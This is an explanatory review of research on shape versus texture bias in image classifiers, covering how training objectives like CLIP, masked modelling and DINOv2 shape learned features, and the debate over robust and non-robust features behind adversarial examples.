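In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate "cat". Networks could still recognise photographs with scrambled shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but hardly any texture. Most researchers nevertheless assumed until about 2018 that classifiers recognise objects by shape, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 suggest.

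### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the assumption with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For animals, the textures were mostly patches of skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so a "bottle texture" was a photograph crowded with bottles. The researchers replaced every photograph that any of their four networks misclassified.

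They then merged one photograph of each kind by style transfer. As in feature visualisation, a program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step, but here it has two targets. The image's activations in a trained network should match those of the object photograph, position by position, and its Gram matrix should match that of the texture photograph. The Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of units k and l:

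G(k, l) = Σ aₖ(p) aₗ(p), summed over all positions p

An entry in the matrix is large if the two units tend to be active in the same places, regardless of where in the image those places are. Matching the matrix therefore reproduces an elephant's wrinkles but not its outline.

This produced 1,280 images, of which 1,200 had a real conflict. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's classes into the same 16 categories. With nₛ answers that match the shape and nₜ that match the texture, the score is

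shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks chose the texture more often than the shape. A network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had a similar preference. A second group of people, told to ignore the shapes and name the texture, still often named the shape.

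Stylized-ImageNet was built to test whether the preference for texture came from the architecture or the training pictures. Fast style transfer was used to repaint every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, which shows that a convolutional network can learn to prefer shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage this. BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 with very small receptive fields, show how little shape information is needed to classify ImageNet pictures. A BagNet with receptive fields only 9 pixels wide reached 70.0% top-five accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet.

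The team also concluded that a shape-based network is more robust. Theirs did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly all the distortions in their own tests. On a standard set of 15 image corruptions, however, its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. A network trained on both kinds of picture had a lower error score of 69.3. Shape bias alone therefore didn't guarantee robustness, and the greater variety of training pictures may account for much of the gain.

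### Cropping, augmentation and training objectives

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) investigated what in ordinary training makes networks prefer texture. They first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn, by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify ambiguous images by either shape or texture. The clearest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, known as Navon figures, because the two cues differ only in size. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to do so.

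One cause of the texture bias was random cropping, a routine part of training. At each step, the program cuts a random rectangle from the photograph, covering 8% to 100% of it, and enlarges it to full size. A small crop from a photograph of a cat contains fur but not the cat's outline, so texture predicts the label more consistently than shape does. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5% when trained with random crops and 28.4% when trained with central ones. AlexNet, VGG-16 and a fourth network also had a higher shape bias with central crops. However, central crops lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

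Augmentation means randomly altering training images to make them more varied. Hermann and colleagues added several kinds of augmentation to a ResNet-50's training, one after another, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
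| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The ratio rose partly because texture answers became rarer, but the share of answers matching the shape also more than tripled, so the network got better at using shape. Its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points.

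The researchers also suspected that ImageNet's labels contributed to the preference for texture. ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar shapes, so telling them apart may require information about the coat. If the labels were responsible, training without them should reduce the preference. To test this, the researchers trained networks on several objectives that don't use labels, froze the convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers to classify ImageNet images.

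ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.9% after ordinary training. The figure was 32.3% when it was trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated, and 14.4% when it was trained to pick out altered copies of the same picture from among other pictures. Rotation training produced a higher score than ordinary training almost entirely because the network gave fewer texture answers (29.8% instead of 48.2%). Its share of shape answers was nearly the same (14.2% instead of 13.5%).

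SimCLR, a similar method, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentation reached 40.4%, so the augmentation probably mattered more than the objective. The study is from 2019 and doesn't cover newer training methods. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides a vision network's training. The wording of a prompt can also change how much some models that take both pictures and text rely on shape.

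A network with a low shape bias can still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the last convolutional layer of two ordinary networks. In AlexNet, the probes identified the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, although AlexNet itself classified most of these images by texture. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Shape was harder to decode from the later layers of both networks, which seem to discard some of the shape information.

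### Objections to the test images

Burgert and colleagues argue that the design of the cue-conflict test biases networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer copies colour and small shapes along with surface texture. The clearest example is the bottle texture, which consists of bottles. A network that labels an image with this texture "bottle" may have detected the shape of a small bottle, yet the test counts the response as texture.

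Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the image than the object does. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives this objection some support. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture was weaker. But the sharp outline against white also makes the shape more conspicuous, so this control doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

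The human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. None of these studies repeated the cue-conflict test with written names, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 95.9% and 22.1%.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance instead of preference. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. The squares in a 3-by-3 grid are about 75 pixels wide and leave many object parts whole, so the researchers treated this as removing global shape. Those in a 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them also breaks up local shape. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly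 preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, this time choosing names from an alphabetical list. The table gives each participant group's or network's remaining accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
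| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about four fifths of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% without local shape. From this, Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on shape, specifically local shape. The same architecture did much better with modern training, which uses stronger augmentation and longer schedules, so the weakness isn't inherent to convolution. The vision transformer showed much the same pattern as the better-trained ResNet-50, and CLIP's results were closest to people's.

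These figures support "local shape" more than shape in general. Disrupting global shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy slightly less than smoothing texture did. Besides removing shape, shuffling creates false edges where squares meet and breaks up any texture with a pattern wider than a square. Some modern augmentation also cuts up or masks pictures, and the researchers acknowledge that networks trained with it may simply be used to such damage. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the set may favour the features that network uses.

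### Photographs, medical images and aerial pictures

The removal test doesn't need pictures with two conflicting classes, so Burgert and colleagues could apply it to kinds of images for which a cue-conflict test would make little sense. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of fifteen collections, five of ordinary photographs, five of medical images and five taken from the air or from space. The collections differ in how many classes they have and how hard they are, so the researchers rescaled the results:

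relative accuracy = (accuracy after removal − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

If a ten-class network's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, for example, its relative accuracy is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

On ordinary photographs, disrupting shape reduced the networks' performance by far the most. Smoothing texture or removing colour had little effect, even though the collections included one of flowers and one of cats and dogs. When the researchers removed two cues at once, the networks performed best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

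Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. Removing colour sharply lowered accuracy on most of the collections, which included stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. Smoothing texture affected accuracy on tissue and blood cells but had little effect on images of retinas and skin.

Networks trained on aerial pictures relied the most on texture, and colour mattered too. Many of their classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are defined by a repeating pattern and have no characteristic outline. A ResNet-50 can therefore rely mainly on shape, colour or texture, depending on what separates its classes. The exact differences between the three domains are less certain, because the same filter removes more from a finely detailed aerial picture than from a portrait of a dog.

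### Showing each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues measured how easily people could recognise the shapes and textures in the cue-conflict images. They asked 88 people to classify 100 pictures each, half by shape and half by texture, with pictures taken from the old test and a new one. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance. For the old images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

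Convolutional networks also did poorly on these images. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues considered only the classes used in the test, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. For example, if a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second but "rabbit" isn't an option, the test records "cat". Many of the answers behind a shape-bias score are therefore not the network's top answer among all 1,000 classes.

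Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each picture presents one cue instead of blending two. People agreed much more about these pictures, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

For each picture i, the researchers find the position rᵢ of the correct class in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. The network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/rᵢ over the N pictures:

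sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

If the correct class ranks first, second and hundredth in three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.50. Texture preference is the sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and an almost exactly balanced 0.49 on the new one.

The old test measures which cue determines a network's answer when both are present, while the new one compares how well a network recognises each cue alone, so the lower number doesn't correct the higher one. The new result also depends on the choice of categories, since strawberries with a less distinctive surface would have lowered the texture score. But it shows that ResNet-50's answers to the old images needn't come from a general weakness at recognising shape.

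Reporting the sensitivities separately also shows when a change in the ratio is misleading. Adversarial training raised shape preference on the old test more than methods meant to teach shape did, but on the new test it didn't increase sensitivity to either cue. Rounding a network's weights to very few bits also raised its shape preference on the old test, even as its accuracy fell. On the new test, its sensitivity to both cues declined.

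The old score also led to contradictory claims about whether shape bias improves accuracy. In Hermann and colleagues' augmentation experiment, accuracy fell as shape bias rose, but among 16 architectures trained the same way, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. Kim and colleagues found the same reversal in a larger set of networks. With their own measure, the more accurate networks were more sensitive to both shape and texture, whether they differed in training or architecture. This suggests that a network benefits from using both cues, although a correlation can't establish that.

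In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) recorded which classes a network assigned to artificial images of 56 textures, such as "striped" or "honeycombed". The network labelled more than 25,000 of these images as objects with over 96% confidence. To find the effect of these textures in real photographs, they compared accuracy on photographs that had a class's usual texture with accuracy on photographs of the same class that had another texture, and found gaps of up to 66 percentage points.

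That figure probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers decided which texture a photograph contained by comparing the network's output for the photograph with its outputs for the texture images. If a network mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb, its output will resemble its output for honeycombed textures, and the method may assign that texture whatever the photograph shows. Texture then appears to have caused the error, when the error determined the texture label. People chose the same texture as the method in 61% of photographs, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so the labels reflect something visible, but not reliably enough to rule out this problem.

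### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues created the Semantic Degradation Index to compare how much damage different operations do. It measures how much harder it becomes, after an operation, to tell categories apart using simple image measurements that don't come from a neural network.

They begin by describing each picture with wavelets, small wave patterns at several scales that record how much coarse and fine detail there is in each part of the picture. Principal component analysis reduces this long list of numbers to at most 512. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories. The researchers fit all these steps to the undamaged pictures and leave them unchanged afterwards. Each picture becomes a point in a space of up to 15 dimensions, and the separation of the categories is

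J = (spread between category averages) / (spread within categories)

The index compares J before and after a change:

SDI = 1 − J(changed) / J(original)

Suppose J is 3 for the original pictures and 1.5 after blurring. The SDI is then 0.5, meaning half of the measured separation is gone. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before blurring.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture. To weaken shape, they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which stretches and bends the picture smoothly without creating seams. They applied both at many strengths and found that, at similar SDI values, blur harmed all five convolutional networks more than grid distortion did. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

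This conclusion requires the index to treat blur and distortion alike, and there is reason to doubt that it does. The researchers fitted the scale to the same 800 pictures that they then damaged. With 512 numbers per picture, discriminant analysis can separate even meaningless categories in a set this small. If the labels were random, those numbers would still account for about 512/799, or 64%, of the variation in the labels. J would then be about 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.8, but close to zero for new pictures. Part of the original J may therefore reflect accidental details of these pictures, and any change to those details would raise the SDI, even if the objects remained just as recognisable.

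Distortion seems more likely to be affected because it moves edges to new positions, which changes the wavelet measurements there, whereas blur weakens fine detail but leaves the coarse layout where it was. If the index overstates the damage from distortion, then a blur is more harmful than a distortion with the same SDI. That would produce the reported result even in a network with no preference. Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier measures of shape because moving a picture by five pixels changes those measures greatly without affecting the picture's category. Calculating the SDI for the same shift would be a useful test of their own measure, as would fitting the scale to one set of pictures and damaging another.

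The researchers report similar trends with three other formulas for separation, which makes it less likely that the choice of ratio explains the result. But these similar trends don't show that wavelet measurements are a fair basis for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the features, operations and pictures they chose.

Matching may not be the main reason their result differs from the earlier one, either. Before matching, they tested one typical setting of each operation. ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion, and three of the other four convolutional networks also did worse under blur. The choice of operations had therefore already produced most of the reversal. Unlike a bilateral filter, Gaussian blur softens outlines as well as surfaces, so some of the damage it does is to shape.

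### Which of these results conflict

Geirhos et al. and Burgert et al. used different tests, and both sets of measurements can be right. Both results would follow if a network detects medium-sized local patterns, such as wrinkles, ears and small bottles, without depending much on their arrangement. Style transfer copies these patterns across the whole image, so such a network would often classify the image by its "texture". Shuffling 37-pixel squares would cut through many of the patterns and sharply lower the network's accuracy, while shuffling larger squares would leave more of them intact.

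Hermann and colleagues' results explain the cue-conflict result. They found that the preference for texture is real on these images but depends heavily on cropping and augmentation. Newer networks can therefore differ widely, and even a single network's classifications vary with the object, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) notes.

Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about whether convolutional networks rely more on shape or texture in ordinary recognition, although both teams use 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. Their individual measurements are compatible, since shuffling and stretching are different operations, but the general rankings they draw from those measurements conflict.

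Unequal damage can't fully explain the earlier result. CLIP kept 75.8% of its accuracy on the pictures with shuffled small squares, about as much as people did, so those pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them. The basic ResNet-50 kept only 27.6%, so the gap must come from something in how it processes pictures. The network may depend on intact local shapes, or the false edges between squares may interfere with its classification. The evidence so far doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't establish whether ordinary convolutional networks rely more on shape or on texture.

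### Visual anagrams

It is easier to test whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, with each pair built from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. At each step of generation, the program combines the changes that would make the first arrangement look more like a wolf with those that would make the second look more like an elephant.

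The Configural Shape Score is the share of picture pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly. Random guessing among the nine categories would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). Unlike shape bias, this score can't rise just because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while one of the same size from SigLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal (76.4% and 75.0%). The best of the 86 models came close to human performance. The published scores are all multiples of about 1.4 points, which suggests that the test used only 72 pairs. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the two transformers is far too large to be due to chance.

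The new local patterns where pieces meet are not enough to identify the animals. The BagNets, which can use only local patterns, scored between 1.4% and 5.5% on this task, although the best of them classified 61.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

Training on stylised pictures, which had greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias, had little or no effect on this score. Adversarial training also raised shape bias without improving the score, which supports Kim and colleagues' doubts about the older measure. Across all the models, shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in the new score. A network can therefore learn to prefer shape over texture without becoming much better at recognising how parts fit together.

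But a low score could have another cause. The generator's instructions specified paintings in black on a grey background, and a network trained only on photographs may fail to recognise a painted wolf in any arrangement. Models trained on pictures from across the web probably had more paintings in their training data.

Doshi and colleagues also compared activations, which partly addresses this problem because it doesn't require a correct answer. In ResNet-50, two pictures made from the same pieces had more similar activations than two different pictures of the same animal, through the last layer. In a large model from EVA-CLIP, another family trained with text, the shared pieces mattered most in early layers, but by the end only the animal affected similarity.

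Limiting each image patch in DINOv2 to information from patches at most two steps away lowered the score sharply, especially when the limit applied to the middle layers. Blocking only those nearby patches hardly changed the score. The ImageNet-trained transformer with the low score depended less on distant patches.

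## How the training objective changes the features

One of the two vision transformers that differed so much on the visual anagrams learned from class labels, and the other learned from captions. They also learned from different pictures, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Most comparisons between published models have this problem. But the loss formulas show what each objective can reward on any set of pictures, and a few experiments have compared objectives using the same pictures.

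### What each loss rewards

With class labels, cross-entropy rewards features that separate the classes but not those that vary only within a class.

Contrastive learning needs no labels. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, recolouring and blurring it at random. The network turns every copy into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. For a copy u whose partner is v, the loss is

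loss = −log( e^(u·v/τ) / Σ e^(u·vₖ/τ) )

The sum runs over the partner and the copies of other pictures processed at the same time, and τ is a small constant. The loss is cross-entropy with pictures in place of classes, because the network has to pick out the partner from the candidates. If τ is 0.1, u·v is 0.9, and nine other copies each have a product of 0.1 with u, the loss is 0.003. If one of those nine products is also 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69.

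The contrastive loss rewards features that two altered copies of a picture share and other pictures lack, and penalises features that the alterations change, such as exact colour or position. Without recolouring, two crops of one photograph would usually have similar colours, and the network could match them by colour alone. If both crops show a cow in the same meadow, the network can also match them by the grass, because the loss does not favour the cow over the background.

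Masked image modelling hides some patches of a picture, and the network predicts them from the rest. In the version called MAE, it predicts their pixels, and the loss is the average squared error over the set M of hidden patches:

loss = (1/|M|) Σ ‖x̂(p) − x(p)‖²

Training a model to predict hidden pixels rewards any feature that helps with the prediction, including lighting and the background, which covers most of a typical ImageNet picture. It doesn't reward detail that the visible patches leave undetermined. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 200, the best prediction is 100. A small mark that distinguishes two bird species covers few pixels, so it barely affects the loss, even though it may determine the class.

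CLIP applies the contrastive loss to pairs of pictures and captions. One network turns the picture into a vector u, and another turns the caption into a vector t. Encoding a visual feature lowers the loss mainly when captions mention it. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and the logit for that class is u·t/τ. The caption's vector t therefore supplies the weights on the image features, so rewording the caption can change CLIP's cue preference without changing u.

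CLIP's loss also uses only one list of numbers per picture, so no patch token has to describe its own patch. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how this affects where features activate. They connected pretrained image networks to a language model through a trained layer, which let them describe patches with dictionary entries that already had names. When an entry's name matched an object in the photograph, they checked whether the patch that activated it most lay inside the box people had drawn around the object.

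With the smallest language model, it did so 20% of the time for CLIP and 93% for DINOv2, whose training combines matching crops with predicting hidden patches. I-JEPA, which predicts a description of hidden regions instead of their pixels, reached 70%. CLIP did better with larger language models but stayed well behind DINOv2. The researchers attribute the differences to the training objectives, and the formulas lend some support to that explanation. However, the three networks also learned from different images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objectives from that of the training images.

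### A spider, a costume and a word

One unit in CLIP responds to photographs of spiders, pictures of the written word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls such units multimodal neurons and reports many more, including units for public figures and fictional characters. The image network receives text only as pixels, so it had to learn to recognise the shapes of the letters.

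The caption loss makes it useful for a unit to respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and text. A photograph of a spider, a drawing of one and a poster with the word on it are all likely to have captions that mention spiders, so the network lowers its loss by giving them similar representations. ImageNet's labels reward grouping photographs of the same kind of spider, but offer no comparable reward for grouping them with the word "spider" or with Spider-Man.

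A unit that responds to both an object and its written name can also cause mistakes. CLIP may classify an apple as an iPod if the apple has a handwritten "iPod" label on it, which Goh and colleagues call a typographic attack. The object and the writing are conflicting cues, so the attack measures which has more influence on the classification. Kauffmann and colleagues' experiment with truck logos came closer to identifying the features responsible, because removing CLIP's text-sensitive units restored the lost accuracy.

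Training on captions may not fully explain these units. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of web images, which often include drawings, posters and packaging, whereas ImageNet consists mainly of photographs of objects. A network trained with labels on CLIP's images might also learn to recognize written words. A unit can also respond to both images and text without joint training on images and captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that some units in a language model trained only on text respond to particular image content. Changing their activations can remove a concept from the caption the model writes.

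### Captions or labels for the same birds

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, trained two copies of a vision transformer, already trained on ImageNet, on the same photographs of 200 bird species. One copy learned to name the species, and the other learned to produce output that a frozen language model could use to write captions such as "this bird has a red crown and a black beak". The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on species names, continuing to train the existing weights in small steps.

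The copy trained on labels throughout reached a final accuracy of 85.7%, close to the 84.7% of the copy that began with captions. The two copies' saliency maps differed more. With one attribution method, 68.5% of the highlighting fell on the background for the copy trained only on labels, compared with 61.4% for the copy that began with captions. With a second method, the shares were 61.2% and 56.4%.

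The captions could explain this. They describe the birds' parts and deliberately leave out the background, so the second network received different information as well as a different objective. It also had ten captions for each picture instead of one label. A second experiment, on cats and dogs, partly addresses the concern about the background. Its captions also described the surroundings, yet the background's share still fell, from 52.8% to 47.9% with the first method.

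These percentages describe the saliency maps and don't measure how much each network relies on the highlighted patches. Kibria and Lafond also masked patches in order of their saliency and recorded the probability of the correct class, averaged over all stages of masking. When they masked the most salient patches first, the average was 0.176 for the network trained on labels and 0.133 for the one trained on captions. They interpret the lower figure as a sign that the caption-trained network depends more on the patches its map highlights. But its average was also lower when they masked the least salient patches first, at 0.705 compared with 0.772. A network that is more sensitive to masking in general would produce both results. Measuring accuracy after replacing the backgrounds would test reliance more directly.

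The difference between the maps suggests that fine-tuning reuses existing features. Both networks went through the same second stage, so any difference between them afterwards must have come from the first. Gradient starvation would predict this reuse once a new last layer can classify most of the pictures using existing detectors. The step size also mattered here, since the transformer's steps were a hundredth the size of the new layer's.

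### What different tasks take from DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, compared the features that different tasks use. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries on DINOv2's last layer, then examined linear layers on top of the frozen network for three tasks: ImageNet classification, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object) and estimating the distance to each part of a scene.

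For a linear layer, each entry's contribution follows from simple algebra. If the activations are approximately Σ zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is an entry's direction and zᵢ its strength, then an output with weights w is approximately

w · Σ zᵢdᵢ = Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ)

The researchers calculated the entry's importance for that output by multiplying the average of zᵢ by w · dᵢ. This measures what the added layer uses, but averaging gives little importance to an entry that matters a great deal in only a few pictures.

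Classification drew on more of the dictionary than the other tasks, perhaps because it has 1,000 outputs. The 50 most important entries for segmentation were all active along the edges of objects. To study depth, Fel and colleagues altered pictures to suppress particular clues, such as shadows, and recorded how the entries responded. They found three main groups of entries, which respond to converging lines, to shadows and gradual changes in light, and to places where fine detail gives way to smoothness. The last group resembles the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. DINOv2 had learned these depth clues without any labels for depth.

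The classification layer also used what the researchers call "Elsewhere" entries. In a picture of a rabbit, such an entry is active on many patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself. It looks like a background detector, but masking the rabbit switches it off. A map of where the entry is active would therefore suggest that the classifier relies on the background, even though the entry depends on the animal. Such entries were among the three most important for several classes, though the published illustrations show only a rabbit, a fox and a cat.

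This seems to conflict with Kravets and colleagues' finding that DINOv2 keeps features in the right place. However, they tested only strongly active entries whose names matched an object, and they checked a single patch for each. An image network can have many entries for rabbits that are active in the right place, along with a few that are active everywhere else.

The version of DINOv2 in this study has four extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch of the picture. Hundreds of entries were active only in the registers, and those the researchers inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur or lighting style. Only one entry was active exclusively in the CLS token.

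### Useful features that people can't see

Adversarial examples are slightly altered photographs that fool a classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations often affect patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs, though many researchers regarded adversarial examples as a malfunction. On the paper's account, a network relies on such patterns because its training objective rewards accuracy, whether or not people can see them.

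They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

average of [ the smallest y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a non-robust feature. For example, suppose one feature averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1. Another averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the values follow a bell curve, each feature alone predicts the class correctly 84% of the time. An attacker who can shift either value by 0.2 can reduce the first feature's average in the first class from 1 to 0.8, but can change the second's from 0.1 to −0.1, so that it usually indicates the wrong class.

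### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that all appeared to have the wrong label. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet. For each training picture, they chose a new class, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary trained classifier assigned it to that class, and made that class the picture's label. A picture of a cat altered to be classified as a dog still looked like a cat, but its label was "dog". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

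| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stronger evidence. If every cat has the label "dog", a network that learns what cats look like will mislabel ordinary cats as dogs. The 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, must therefore come from the alterations, which contained something that also helps to recognise unaltered dogs.

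In the version with random labels, some of the accuracy came from features that people would recognise, because altering a picture towards "dog" can add a faint trace of them. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the randomly relabelled pictures, but only 6.8% when trained on those with a fixed relabelling. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the result with the fixed relabelling.

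In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He searched for alterations that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the right answer. These alterations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his alterations, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, because it had learned to associate the visible objects with their wrong labels.

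In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to rule them out. They pointed out that the alterations that taught a new network nothing were also the ones that didn't fool other networks. This fits their explanation that attacks usually carry over from one network to another because both have learned the same fragile features.

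It is less certain how much a network prefers these features to visible ones. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary attacks that limited the change to each pixel, the new network followed the fragile features in 23.7% of photographs and the visible object in 40.4%. When the attacks limited the total change instead, the figures were 33.2% for the fragile features and 27.3% for the visible object.

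In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute what should count as a feature. They built one set of pictures containing only the features of an ordinary classifier, which look like noise, and another containing only the robust features of an adversarially trained one. They used each set to train networks with labels, contrastive learning, masked patches and diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from pictures. The noise-like pictures worked well only with labels, while the pictures with robust features worked well with all four objectives.

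Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training objective. Their results support this for the features they tested, but those features came from networks trained on labels, so the test favoured label training. It also put masked training at a disadvantage, because filling in hidden patches of noise-like pictures means predicting a lot of noise. Contrastive or masked training could still produce non-robust features of its own. That would fit their finding that attacks designed for one objective seldom worked on networks trained with another.

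*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a different cause. If features share units, an attack might raise one feature's activation by adding small amounts of many unrelated features.

### Why robust networks have clearer gradients

Adversarial training changes the objective so that fragile features stop being useful. At each step, it looks for the small change to the picture that raises the loss most, and trains on the changed picture:

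loss = average of [ the largest L(x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ]

Networks trained to be robust also have gradients that make more sense to people. In an ordinary network, the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels often looks like speckle, while in a robust one it tends to follow the visible object.

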